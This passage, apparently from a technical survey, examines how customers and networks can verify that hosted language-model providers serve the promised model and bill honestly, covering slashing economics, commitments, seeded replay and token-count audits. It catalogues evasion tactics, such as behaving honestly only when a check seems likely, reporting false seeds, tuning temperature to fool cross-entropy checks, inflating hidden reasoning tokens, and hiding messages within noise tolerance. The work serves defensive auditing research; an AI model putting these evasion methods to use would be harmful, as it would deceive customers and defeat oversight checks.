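The first term is the stake that deters cheating on a single request. The second is the discounted value of everything the provider could save by cheating in later rounds. If cheating saves 2 cents per request, the first term is $10 and the second is 38 cents.

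### Rounds and requests

The 3.8% figure depends on what counts as a round. Shang and colleagues set a round to one day and estimate the discount factor from how often providers leave per day, but their audit rate and saving are for a single request. The figure is therefore correct only for a provider that answers one request a day. Shang and colleagues themselves write that a provider may answer 10,000 to 1,000,000 requests before it leaves.

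Their discount factor of 0.92 to 0.98 also doesn't match their data. They estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of providers leave per day and that tying up the deposit costs up to 0.02% per day, which together imply a factor between about 0.985 and 0.995. The table applies their formula to a saving of 2 cents per request, with the same audit rate and slashing fraction as before.

| Requests per day | Daily discount factor | Stake needed |
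|---|---|---|
| A single request, no later ones | – | $10.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | $10.38 |
| 1 | 0.995 | $13.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | about $400 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | about $4,000 |

A provider that answers 1,000 requests a day for about 20 days can save roughly $390 by cheating on all of them. If the network can take only the provider's $10 deposit, the provider will cheat.

### Do existing networks fail the test?

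Shang and colleagues estimate how much a provider could gain by always cheating, as a share of an honest provider's income. With a discount factor of 0.95, the estimated gain is 5.4% to 8.2% for EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% for VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% for Sertn.

These estimates are doubtful. For Sertn, the paper lists an audit rate of 0.5%, a slashing fraction of 10% and a saving of 15% to 25% of the fee. With these values, the paper's formula gives a gain of about 0.2%, roughly a tenth of the reported figure. The formula also assumes that the deposit only just meets the one-request condition. With EigenAI-like settings and a saving of a quarter of the fee, the paper's one-request condition requires a deposit of about 130 times the fee, but the paper reports that real deposits are 1,000 to 10,000 times the fee. Those networks would easily pass the stricter test. At 1,000 requests a day, though,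 the required deposit rises to about 5,000 times the fee, so some providers would pass and others would fail.

The descriptions of the networks don't quite fit the model either. The EigenAI paper gives no audit rate or slashing fraction, and VeriLLM's example fines are fixed amounts, which don't shrink with the deposit. The mathematical result holds for any network that fines a fixed percentage of the remaining deposit and audits at a constant rate. How much money anyone could make from it today is unknown.

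### A repair that uses the provider's record

Shang and colleagues propose three changes that make the penalty depend on what the provider did before.

- **Audits that follow suspicion.** The network keeps a suspicion score for each provider, based on signs such as unusual token statistics, changes in response time and disagreement with other providers. The audit rate starts at 1% and rises with the score.
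- **Fines that follow reputation.** The network estimates the probability that the provider is a cheat. A newcomer starts at 5%, clean audits lower the estimate, and a failed audit raises it to 100%. The fine rises with it, from 20% of the stake to 50%.
- **Delayed release of the stake.** A provider that wants to leave gets its deposit back gradually over 200 rounds, and the network can still slash the rest during that time.

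The first change only works if cheating leaves visible signs. To measure these signs, the researchers simulated a provider that promised Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters but substituted 4-bit versions or smaller models. They tested nine combinations of promised and substitute models and varied the share of requests on which the provider cheated. In every combination, the signal rose quickly at first and then more slowly as this share increased. For the 4-bit version of the smallest promised model, the signal was about $0.57\,q^{0.83}$, where $q$ is the share of dishonest requests. Cheating on 10% of requests would produce a signal of 0.08, which would eventually raise the provider's audit rate from 1% to about 5%. Cheating on every request would raise it to about 29%.

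Cheaper substitutes were also easier to spot, so the providers with the most to gain would face the most audits. But the prompts came from templates, and customers' requests vary much more. A provider could also try to imitate the promised model's statistics. If it succeeded and kept its savings, the audit rate would stay at 1%.

In simulations with a base audit rate of 20%, providers using the best strategy with a constant cheating rate gained 9.4% and 13.6% under two ordinary slashing rules, and 6.2% under the new mechanism, which started with lower fines. When the researchers raised the new mechanism's initial fine from 10% to 20% of the stake, the gain fell to 2.9%, and at 30% it disappeared. The simulated audit rates are far above the 1% that the researchers suggest for real use, and their proof covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate.

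A larger problem is that the mechanism still can't take more than the deposit. By the paper's calculation, a deposit of 0.23 times the fee for a round is enough in one setting, although cheating saves 0.25 times that fee every round. A provider could lose the whole deposit after one round and still profit from cheating, as long as the network let it continue. Such a small deposit can deter cheating only if the network also expels the provider.

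Another weakness of reputation-based fines is that a caught provider can register again under a new name and face fines of about 21.5% instead of 50%. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2026) proves that no slashing rule can prevent both attacks in which the extra identities take part and attacks in which their owner keeps them out.

### Expulsion, top-ups and noisy audits

One simpler way to stop the penalty from shrinking is to take the whole deposit after the first failed audit and expel the provider. A cheater then also loses its future income. With an audit rate of 1%, a discount factor of 0.95 and a stake that just meets the one-request condition, the cheater would earn 16% less than an honest provider.

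A network could also require providers to restore their deposit after every fine before they accept more work. Each dishonest request would then carry the same expected fine, $afS_0$, so the one-request condition would be enough to deter cheating however long the relationship lasts. A provider could leave instead of restoring its deposit, but it would already have faced the full expected fine on every request where it cheated. A fixed dollar fine has the same effect while the deposit is large enough to cover it. The gap that Shang and colleagues found is therefore easy to avoid if the auditor makes no mistakes.

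They also consider networks that expel a provider once its stake falls below a minimum, and conclude that expulsion makes almost no difference. That conclusion again depends on how they define a round. If the minimum is 10% of the initial stake and each fine takes 20% of what is left, the provider has to fail 11 audits, which takes about 1,100 dishonest requests at an audit rate of 1%. At one request a day, that is three years. At 1,000 requests a day, the network would expel the cheater after about a day, and the loss of the remaining income could be a strong deterrent.

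The main reason to keep fines small is that audits can be wrong. Wang and colleagues report that their test catches 99.85% of attacks but also rejects 1.9% of honest results. If a network checked 1% of requests with this test and allowed no appeal, it would wrongly fine an honest provider about once every 5,300 requests. If each fine took the whole deposit, an honest provider handling 1,000 requests a day would lose its deposit about every five days. Even if each fine took only 20% of the remaining deposit, the provider would lose about two thirds of its deposit in a month on average.

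The reputation system makes false alarms more harmful. Once the estimated probability of cheating reaches 100%, clean audits can't lower it, because updating by Bayes' rule leaves a probability of 100% unchanged. One false alarm would leave an honest provider with higher fines forever. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that real audits are noisy but leave that noise out of their main model.

EigenAI's exact comparison avoids statistical errors, so it could support harsher fines. During testing, however, Alves and colleagues found that faulty memory changed some outputs, so an honest provider could have lost part of its stake. They now require providers to turn on error correction.

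### Losing the customer instead of a deposit

Most companies that buy access to a hosted model don't hold a deposit from the provider. If they catch it cheating, they can take their business elsewhere. Suppose an honest provider makes a profit of $v$ on each request, a cheating one makes $v+g$, and the customer leaves for good after the first failed audit. With the same audit rate and discount factor as before, honesty pays if

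$$\frac{v}{1-\beta} \ge \frac{v+g}{1-\beta(1-a)}, \quad\text{or}\quad g \le v\,\frac{\beta a}{1-\beta}$$

With $a = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.95$, the penalty deters cheating on a customer who sends one request a day only if the saving is below 19% of the honest profit, but for a customer who sends 1,000 requests a day, it deters cheating even when the saving is up to 195 times that profit. A large customer therefore has much more influence than a small one, even if both audit the same share of their requests.

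Unlike a deposit, future business doesn't shrink each time the provider cheats. But the threat of losing it deters cheating only if the provider expects the relationship to last and earns something from honest service. In a very competitive market, $v$ may be close to zero, so the provider has little to lose. Resellers that can close and reopen under another name also have less to fear. A customer who leaves after a false alarm punishes an honest provider and may end up with a worse one.

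### Choosing among rivals

*Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for one customer to discipline several providers by choosing which of them get its requests. The customer calculates each answer's net value by scoring the answer and subtracting the price. As in the model of Artola Velasco and colleagues, a provider can cheat on both the cost of the answer and the token count.

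In this model, an honest provider spends its whole price on the service and makes no profit, so the prospect of serving more requests honestly gives it no reason to avoid cheating. The customer has to offer another incentive, so it uses a four-phase mechanism that lets the provider cheat on a limited number of requests.

1. The customer sends the same number of requests to every provider and calculates the average net value of each one's answers.
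2. The best provider gets most of the remaining requests. The customer tells it the runner-up's score, and the provider has to keep its own average at or above that score, with a small allowance for chance.
3. If the winner succeeds, it gets a batch of requests without any checks. The other providers get a batch too.
4. Every provider gets further unchecked requests, and it gets more of them if its answers in the first phase were good and its reported token counts were low.

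Suppose honest service from three providers is worth 10, 7 and 4 cents per request to the customer, after payment. The first provider wins the customer's business, learns that it has to deliver only 7 cents of value, and can keep the rest by using a cheaper model or padding its bill. The customer gets roughly the value of the second-best service, much as the winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid. All three providers have an incentive to show their true quality at the start because the requests at the end are unchecked.

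Cao and colleagues prove that, over a long series of requests, no mechanism of this kind can guarantee the customer more than the second-best provider's value. To get any of the additional value the best provider could offer, the customer would have to reward that provider with more requests than the customer has.

The mechanism was tested in a simulation with a million requests and three providers, each with three real models to choose from. The task was to solve maximum-flow problems, which involve finding how much can pass through a network of pipes with limited capacity. The strongest provider, whose best model was GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, earned the most when it followed the strategy the mechanism is meant to encourage. Under that strategy, the customer got a total net value of about 611,000, roughly a quarter less than the 808,000 it would have got if that provider had been completely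 honest.

The approach also needs conditions that many customers can't meet. The customer must be able to score every answer, which is easy for maximum-flow problems but hard for legal advice. The providers must know in advance how well their models will do. They must not collude, although the two best would both profit if the winner paid the runner-up to do badly on purpose. The customer must also be honest, but it could gain by misstating how many requests it will use for the first phase.

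The mechanism doesn't test whether a provider kept to its specification. A provider could serve an 8-bit version under the full model's name and pass every check, as long as the answers were equally good.

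## Which ways of cheating on the output remain open?

A provider that knows how audits work can look for ways to cheat that an audit is likely to miss. Bruckner distinguishes three kinds of provider by how much effort they make. An oblivious provider swaps the model regardless of what customers send. A filtering provider watches for test questions and sends those to the real model. An emulating provider tries to make a cheaper model answer like the real one. An audit that sends a fixed list of questions can reliably catch only the oblivious provider.

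An auditor with logs, seeds and the model's weights is much harder to fool, but some forms of cheating still get through.

### Honest only when watched

The simplest evasion is to run the real model whenever a check seems likely. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could do this for every request at temperature zero and use a degraded model for the rest, which would preserve most of its savings. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises questions from public benchmarks and sends them to the real model. A provider could also cheat less often when a customer's requests look like an audit, for example because they repeat the same prompt. Replaying the test answers wouldn't expose the cheating, because the real model produced them.

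Some auditors try to make their tests hard to recognise. *KBF* (2026) describes an audit that generates new questions resembling ordinary requests. It keeps those that the official model answers consistently and, where useful, those that a cheaper model answers differently. The audit detected all 155 substitutions it was tried on and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests. Bruckner's questions, such as a request for a random number, can be reworded endlessly, but he hasn't tested whether the fingerprint still works after rewording. In the network that Wang and colleagues designed, the same machines answer requests and check other machines' answers. Both kinds of task arrive in the same format, so a machine can't distinguish them.

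When an auditor chooses from requests that the provider has already served, the provider can't tell in advance which ones will be audited, so it can't cheat only on the others. This holds only if the auditor can choose from all the traffic. For example, if some customers' contracts forbid the provider to keep logs, it can still cheat those customers without being caught.

The choice of what to check also has to be unpredictable. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) ranks a model's layers by how strongly errors in them affect the output, so that an auditor can check the most sensitive ones first. For GPT-2, checking half the layers this way covers 65% of the total sensitivity, compared with 54% for a random half. But a provider that knows the ranking can cheat in the unchecked layers, so the auditor has to keep its choice secret or accept some risk of missing the cheating.

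### Commit, then sample

Choosing which answers to audit after they have been produced doesn't prevent cheating if the provider can still change its records. The provider could run the real model over only the chosen answers to produce their activation fingerprints.

A commitment prevents this. It is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a record, which the provider hands over before it knows what the auditor will check. In the form that Guo and colleagues give, it is

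$$c = \mathrm{Hash}(m \,\|\, r)$$

where $m$ is the record, $r$ is a random string and $\|$ means that the two are joined together. The hash function turns any amount of data into a short string. Anyone who later receives $m$ and $r$ can recompute $c$, but finding a different record that gives the same $c$ is practically impossible. The random string keeps outsiders from guessing the record from its fingerprint.

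For a hosted model, the order would be:

1. The customer sends a request, and the customer or a fixed rule determines the seed.
2. The provider returns the answer with a commitment to the full record, including the prompt as the model received it, the settings, the tokens and any activation fingerprints.
3. Later, a public source of random numbers determines which requests the auditor will check.
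4. The provider reveals those records. The auditor compares them with the commitments and with the customer's copy, and then replays them.

The idea is older than language models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, trace it to earlier work on catching remote computers that skipped assigned tasks or made up results. Their system records a model's intermediate results during fine-tuning and inference, and the customer later picks parts of the computation to check. In Guo and colleagues' scheme, keeping the necessary records and committing to them slowed the server by 1% or less.

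Lim and Yong measured how quickly a cheating provider can find a record that passes the audit if it can work out from the record which parts the auditor will check. In their test on GPT-2, the auditor checked 10 of 25 parts at random, which should have caught the cheating 65% of the time. The cheater needed an average of three attempts of 12.5 milliseconds each. The longest of 200 searches took 16 attempts.

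Drawing the random number after the commitment stops this search only if each request has exactly one valid record. A provider that registered several records in advance could wait for the random number and then reveal whichever record suited the provider best. It would gain the same advantage if it could choose which random number counted, or if every retry of a request led to a new draw. Someone other than the provider therefore has to record when each commitment arrived and reject duplicates.

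Lim and Yong leave that service for others to build. Xia and colleagues require the sample to be chosen using the first value that drand, a public source of random numbers, publishes after the record is final. The version they tested generated its random numbers locally, so neither group has tested the complete sequence.

### False seeds and missing records

A commitment shows that the provider hasn't changed a record since it was made, but the record may have been false from the start. For example, a provider could log an answer from the real model and send the customer a different one. This wouldn't save any computation, because the provider would still have to generate the logged answer, but it could be used to insert advertising into the text. The customer's copy would expose the difference, and if the provider signs each answer, the customer can prove which text it received.

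A false seed is harder to notice, because the customer never sees the random draws. The provider could write an answer with a cheaper model and then look for a seed that would have led the real model to the same text. The chance that a random seed works equals the real model's probability of producing the whole answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average cross-entropy was about 0.5 per token, so the chance for a typical 100-token answer is about $e^{-50}$, or 2 in $10^{22}$. But if the answer is a single word with a probability of 10%, the provider needs only about ten tries. False seeds are therefore a danger mainly for very short answers, such as a yes or no in automated grading.

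In Guo and colleagues' scheme, the provider draws the seed. The proof shows that the tokens follow from that seed, but not that the provider drew it at random, so the provider could try many seeds and keep one that gives an output it prefers. If the customer sends the seed with the request, the provider can't do this.

A provider could also claim to have lost the records of its dishonest answers. If its contract excuses the loss of up to 1% of records, it can cheat on 1% of requests and claim to have lost those records. A missing record therefore has to count as a failed audit, just like a refusal to answer, and the auditor has to choose which outputs to check before the provider is allowed to delete its logs.

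### Deviations small enough to pass as noise

Every statistical audit tolerates some difference between the provider's output and the replay, so a provider can cheat within that tolerance. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), which checks part of the model's arithmetic, explicitly counts any change within the calibrated error as rounding noise, not as an attack.

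How much a provider can save this way depends on how the auditor sets the tolerance. If the auditor accepts any provider that scores no worse than a copy with an 8-bit KV cache, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest, it would probably also pass a provider that had halved the memory for its weights by going from 16 bits to 8. On all three models they tested, a version with 8-bit weights scored about the same as the version with the 8-bit cache, or slightly better. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, the average scores were 0.01 and 0.02. To rule this out, the auditor has to base the tolerance on honest runs instead.

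The tolerance also allows a provider to choose between tokens that are almost tied. Song calls the range where this is possible the "manipulation band" and proposes publishing its size. Choosing between these tokens wouldn't save any computation, but a provider could do it to influence the text slightly or hide a message in it.

It is less clear whether many small numerical changes could add up to a different answer. *TAO* (2025) measured the differences between devices at each step of three neural networks, including Qwen3-8B, and found that they were typically between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ and didn't grow systematically from one layer to the next. An attacker would have to coordinate many tiny changes to alter an answer while staying within this range. However, Lim and Yong cite Or Zamir, who constructed networks that compute the same function as ordinary ones but let small deviations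 at each layer steer the final result. The provider would have to install the weights of such a network, so the danger is smaller for an open-weight model whose exact weights are part of the specification.

Matching hardware or activation fingerprints would leave less room for such changes. Where the model and chips support it, Cankaya's exact replay would leave none.

### A few dishonest answers among many

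A provider can cheat on only a fraction of requests, which saves less than cheating on all of them but is harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. Tests that use only the output text detect it unreliably. When a provider swapped the model on 10% of requests, *API-TAIL* detected the swap with 200 queries in 33% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the prompts.

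Replaying a dishonest answer can expose it if the auditor picks it, but averaging scores over many answers can hide it. If the provider uses a 4-bit model for a tenth of its requests, the average score rises by only a tenth as much as if it used that model for all of them. Detecting this smaller rise takes roughly 100 times as many tokens. The auditor should therefore also score each answer separately. Guo and colleagues do this because a provider that treats requests differently can blur the overall statistics. A single answer is enough to detect a change as small as an 8-bit cache only if the auditor uses activation fingerprints.

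Random audits offer little protection against a provider that wants to change one particular answer. If the auditor checks 1% of requests, that answer has a 99% chance of going unchecked. Since the provider has kept a record, a customer who finds an answer suspicious can ask for a check, but this helps only if the change is noticeable. Guo and colleagues assume in their analysis that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests.

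### Matching the average

Some audits reduce a provider's answers to a single number, such as the average cross-entropy. A provider can match that number without running the right model. In the earlier three-token example, the real model picks A 57% of the time, B 35% and C 8%. The tokens' cross-entropies are 0.55, 1.05 and 2.55, so the average is about 0.88. A model that picked them 64%, 26% and 10% of the time would also average about 0.88, although it would pick B much less often.

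In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, lowering the temperature hid quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B from detection by cross-entropy. Quantization tends to make a model's text a little less probable, while a lower temperature makes it more probable, so the right temperature brings the average cross-entropy back to that of the real model. Adjusting the temperature costs nothing, so a provider would keep all its savings from quantization.

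Adjusting the temperature to match the expected average cross-entropy didn't work against Token-DiFR, because the individual tokens were still wrong. For the 4-bit version, lowering the temperature even raised the average Token-DiFR score slightly, from 0.04 to 0.05. It did reduce another sign of cheating, the share of tokens that the top-k and top-p filters should have removed, from 0.92% to 0.39%. This was a simple manipulation aimed at cross-entropy, so manipulations aimed at Token-DiFR itself might still work.

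At temperature zero, a provider can't adjust its average as much, because the server always picks the most likely token. The provider could generate several answers and send the most probable one, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that this would cost money and slow the service.

### Text that the real model never wrote

Activation fingerprints show that the promised model processed a text, but a cheaper model may have written it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would be unprofitable, because the provider would still have to run the promised model to produce a valid fingerprint. If the provider has to commit to a fingerprint for every answer before the auditor chooses which ones to check, it has to run the promised model on every answer. It then does the same arithmetic as an honest provider and also pays to run the cheaper model.

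This argument is weak because replaying a finished text is 3 to 5 times as fast as generating it. Suppose a provider sells Llama-3.1-405B but writes the answers with the 70-billion-parameter version, at about 17% of the cost if cost is proportional to size. Replaying each answer through the large model would add 20% to 33%. The provider would then spend 37% to 50% of what honest service costs, not counting the extra memory for the second model. Fingerprints alone therefore reduce the gain from this kind of cheating but may not eliminate it.

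Seeded replay prevents this form of cheating. The provider could still draft an answer with a small model and check it with the large one, but it would have to replace each wrong token and continue from there. This would save the provider some time, but the final answer would be the one that the large model and the seed determine, which is what the customer paid for.

Guo and colleagues make a similar argument about faked logits. Their audit requires the tokens to follow from the logits that the provider committed to. If a provider could compute logits closer to the real model's with little work, it could also use them to write better answers, so they conclude that the provider gains nothing by faking logits. The proof assumes that the provider always gives customers the best approximation of the real model that its computing budget allows.

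A provider can also save the whole cost of generating an answer by sending a stored one when a question is repeated. If the real model wrote the stored answer, its fingerprint will be valid. Above temperature zero, a replay with a new seed will usually show that the answer doesn't fit, unless the answer was so predictable that the seed hardly mattered. Bruckner looked for signs of stored answers, which would never vary and would arrive almost instantly. Of 2,040 cases in which a model always gave the same reply to a question, only 14 were unusually fast, and none was fast enough to suggest a stored answer.

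### Speculative decoding

Karvonen and colleagues estimate that speculative decoding, in which a large model checks a small model's draft, can make a server 2 to 3 times as fast. A provider can go faster still by relaxing the rule for accepting draft tokens, so that more of the small model's tokens end up in the output. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several published methods that do this, with a small shift away from the large model's behaviour. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) warns that such methods can reduce quality and distort the distribution of answers in ways that are easy to overlook, and that the effects may vary between tasks and languages. A provider that relaxed the rule without telling customers would be serving a mixture of two models under the large one's name.

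Nobody knows yet how well seeded replay would detect this. Even the standard version needs a special audit based on a log of how each token was generated, and Karvonen and colleagues have only sketched that audit. For complicated sampling rules, they suggest a simulation in which the auditor adds small random errors to the logits, runs the provider's sampling program perhaps 1,000 times and counts how often it picks the token that the provider served. They haven't tested the simulation on speculative decoding or on constrained decoding, which forces an answer into a fixed format.

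Song avoids the problem by disallowing standard speculative decoding. In his scheme, the large model's logits and the seed determine the right token at each position, and the server keeps the small model's draft only up to the first token that differs from the right one. The auditor can then check the final tokens without knowing what the small model proposed. The provider still has some choice between near-tied tokens. Providers would also have to change their software.

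### Changes that the specification doesn't cover

An audit can only test what the provider promised. If the specification doesn't mention hidden instructions, a provider can tell the model to keep its reasoning short and record that instruction truthfully in the log. The replay will match because the model did receive that prompt. The provider can likewise drop the older part of a long conversation to save the cost of processing it.

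To detect such changes, the auditor has to reconstruct the prompt from the customer's request instead of taking it from the provider's log. Under Song's scheme, the provider can still use its own instructions, but it has to commit in advance to templates for system prompts, tool instructions and reasoning effort, so that it can't quietly rewrite them.

Slower service leaves no trace in the text. A provider can save money by running fewer, busier servers, which makes customers wait, and the replayed answers will still be correct. Song's scheme gives two service tiers the same model identifier if they differ only in scheduling, so its proofs wouldn't show whether a customer who paid for priority received it. Customers can time the answers themselves, but the network may also cause delays.

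A provider can also avoid failing an audit by promising less. If it lists its numerical precision as "unknown", as OpenRouter's labels allow, it can use any precision without breaking its promise. Cai and colleagues note that several large providers restricted an API feature after researchers used it to reconstruct the models' full logits. Providers have good reasons to protect their models, but such restrictions also deprive auditors of evidence. A marketplace or a large customer could respond by requiring a minimum specification from providers.

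| Strategy | Would a seeded replay show it? | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the real model only when a check seems likely | Not on the test requests, but yes on the others | Choosing from all real traffic after the provider has served it |
| Preparing evidence after the auditor has chosen | Not if the provider can still change the record | One commitment per request before the random choice |
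| Reporting a false seed | Usually, except for very short answers | A seed set by the customer or a fixed rule |
| Losing the records of dishonest answers | No, because there is nothing to replay | Treating a missing record as a failed audit |
| Deviations within the tolerance for noise | Not reliably | Matching hardware, activation fingerprints or exact replay |
| Cheating on very few requests | Only if the auditor picks one of them | More audits, separate scores for each answer, checks on request |
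| Adjusting the temperature to match the average cross-entropy | Yes, in the tests so far | Seeded replay instead of cross-entropy alone |
| Running the real model over text from a cheaper one | Yes, but activation fingerprints alone would not | Seeded replay together with fingerprints |
| Sending stored answers | Usually, above temperature zero | A new seed for every request |
| Relaxed speculative decoding | Untested | Logging how each token arose, or a rule that the large model and the seed fix every token |
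| Hidden instructions or shortened context | Only if the auditor reconstructs the prompt | Prompt templates fixed in the specification |
| Slower service | No | Response times measured by customers |
| A vague specification | No, because nothing was promised | Minimum specifications set by marketplaces or large customers |

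## Can the bill be audited as well as the text?

A provider can run the right model, return its exact output and still bill too much. Anyone can multiply the price by the number of tokens, which is how Lin and colleagues caught two resellers overcharging for GPT-4o. The number of tokens is harder to check because the provider reports it.

The bill can be too high in three ways. The provider can overstate the number of tokens in the visible text. It can overstate the amount of reasoning, which the customer pays for but never sees. Or it can count honestly but make the model write, think or sample more than the customer needed.

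### The same text in more tokens

In the Damascus example, the model generates "Dam" and "ascus", and the provider bills for "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". In the principal-agent model of Artola Velasco and colleagues, the false report doesn't affect the cost of generating the answer. If $r_o$ is the price per token, it changes the provider's profit by

$$r_o \cdot (\text{tokens reported} - \text{tokens generated}) - c_\pi$$

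where $c_\pi$ is the cost of working out the false report. Splitting tokens at random costs almost nothing. At the extreme, a provider could report every character as a separate token. For English text, this would roughly quadruple the bill for the output.

Competition can make the problem worse. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, and a dishonest one charges $5 but reports twice as many tokens as it generates. Both earn the same per answer, but the dishonest one looks cheaper and attracts more customers.

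Providers could be required to disclose the probability of every token they report. This would help expose false splits, because a model would hardly ever write "Damascus" in four pieces, and filters such as top-p would usually make this impossible. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. At a temperature of 1.3, the researchers' simple search found plausible splits that raised the token count of Llama-3.2-1B by 11.2% at a top-p of 0.99, 1.8% at 0.95 and 0.28% at 0.90. The search worked only at temperatures above 1. Disclosure therefore limits this kind of overcharging to a few percent in most settings, but doesn't remove the incentive.

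### A running test of the token count

In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) propose a test for an auditor who knows the model's token probabilities. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text. The auditor runs the model several times, blocking every token that would lead to a different text, and gives more weight to the runs that the unrestricted model would have been more likely to produce.

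The evidence from answer $i$ is the difference between the reported count and this estimate, $E_i$. The auditor starts with a score of $M_0 = 1$ and updates it after every answer:

$$M_i = M_{i-1}\,(1 + \lambda E_i)$$

The score works like the money of a gambler who bets that the provider is cheating, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bets. If the provider is honest, $E_i$ is zero on average, so the gambler gains nothing on average. An auditor who flags the provider when the score reaches 20 therefore has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of ever flagging an honest one, however many answers it examines. This is useful for continuous audits, because an ordinary test with a 5% error rate would eventually flag every provider if repeated.

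For Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers used a $\lambda$ of 0.07. If a provider adds three tokens to every answer, the score grows by about 21% per answer and passes 20 after 16 answers. If it adds one token, this takes about 45 answers. These figures ignore random variation. In the experiments, the test detected simulated cheaters within about 70 answers, and it flagged no honest providers in 150 audits of each of three models.

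The auditor can also run the test on old bills and catch a provider that has since stopped cheating, as long as customers saved the answers and the reported token counts. The main obstacle is access to the probabilities. An auditor has this access for open-weight models, but would need the lab's cooperation or a legal right to get it for closed ones. The dishonest providers in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show whether any real provider splits tokens to raise its bills.

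### Charging by the character

A different pricing rule could remove the provider's incentive to report a false split. Every way of splitting a text into tokens would have to cost the same. Since single characters are themselves tokens, the price of "Damascus" would have to equal the sum of the prices of its eight letters. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, among pricing rules that add up a price for each token, only those that charge by character have this property.

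To switch to charging by the character, a provider multiplies its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. At $50 per million tokens and four characters per token, the new price is $12.50 per million characters. "Damascus" then costs a hundredth of a cent, the same as two tokens did before, and the customer can check the bill by counting characters.

When a provider charges by the character, its costs still depend on tokens, so its profit varies from one answer to the next. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, a provider that had earned a 20% margin on every answer when charging by the token still made a profit on 92.4% of them when charging by the character. It lost money on answers with few characters per token, many of which were not in English. The theorem allows different prices for different characters, so a provider could charge more for scripts that its model splits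 into small pieces. Charging by the character would also reward providers for developing models that fit more text into each token.

Charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from making answers longer, however. It also doesn't help with text that the customer can't see.

### Reasoning that the customer pays for but cannot see

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), most major providers return only the answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning, but charge for all the tokens. The paper gives an example of an API call with 2,624 reasoning tokens, which would cost 13 cents at the September 2026 price of GPT-6 Astra. Providers have a legitimate reason to hide the reasoning, because competitors could use it to train their own models.

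Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *CoIn* that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. At ten to one, a provider that overstates the number of reasoning tokens by 10% adds about 9% to the cost of the output without changing the answer the customer sees.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls this token inflation, and uses the term call inflation for a similar problem with hidden calls in AI agent services. It proposes that auditors check whether the reported number of reasoning tokens is reasonable for the question and answer, and whether those tokens contributed to the answer.

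For the first check, *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens* estimates the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer. This can expose a provider that bills for 50,000 tokens of reasoning about a simple question, but probably not one that adds 10%, because the length of honest answers varies too much. Yuan and colleagues found that even answers to the same question varied in length when they changed the hardware.

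Sun and colleagues' method, CoIn, covers both checks. It requires the provider to cooperate but doesn't reveal the full reasoning:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks. It uses a model chosen by the auditor to compute embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, for each token and each block.
2. It hashes these embeddings, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash is left. Engineers call the structure a Merkle tree. The final hash commits the provider to the whole set, and the provider sends it to the auditor.
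3. A customer who wants an audit picks some of the tokens at random. The provider gives the auditor their embeddings and the hashes needed to recompute the final one. If the result matches, the tokens were part of the original commitment.
4. Two small neural networks judge whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. This is meant to expose filler text that the provider added to raise the count.

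In tests on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about medicine, code, mathematics and general questions, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated token counts. When only 10% of the tokens were false, it detected 40.1%. After a failed check, the customer picks further blocks, and the auditor flags the provider only if every check fails. This protects honest providers whose model's reasoning wandered off the subject, but it also gives dishonest providers more chances to pass.

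A more basic weakness is that neither the Merkle tree nor the neural networks show that the model generated the tokens. The tree proves only that the provider committed to a certain number of tokens, and the networks assess only whether the tokens look relevant. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that providers could inflate their token counts and still pass three published audits, including CoIn and the running test above, because the audits relied on evidence from the providers. The researchers conclude that auditors need evidence that the provider doesn't control.

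### Longer answers from the right model

A provider can also raise the bill without misreporting anything. For example, it can add a hidden instruction to explain answers at length, then charge for the tokens the model really wrote. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested five ways of making models write more, which changed the prompt, its internal representation or the model's weights. With each method, four open-weight models wrote at least ten times as much on average. Their accuracy on 500 science questions fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. Normal answers to such questions are short, so the increase would probably be smaller for tasks that already need long answers.

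The length of an answer doesn't reveal the padding, because the customer doesn't know how long it would have been otherwise. Chen and colleagues' audit, published in September 2026, instead relies on the fact that padding has diminishing returns. A first intervention makes the model much less likely to stop writing, but a second one has little further effect. The auditor therefore asks each question twice, in separate requests, and adds a request for a longer answer to one of them. If the lengths are $L_0$ without this request and $L_1$ with it, the relative increase is

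$$R = \frac{\max(L_1 - L_0,\, 0)}{L_0 + 1}$$

A question scores 0 points if $R$ is above 0.6, 1 point if the answer gets longer but $R$ is no more than 0.6, and 2 points if the answer doesn't get longer. For example, an honest service might go from 40 tokens to 200, which gives an $R$ of 3.9 and no points. A service that already pads its answers might go from 400 to 450, which gives an $R$ of 0.12 and 1 point. The auditor asks 20 questions, adds up the three highest scores and flags the service if the total is at least 3.

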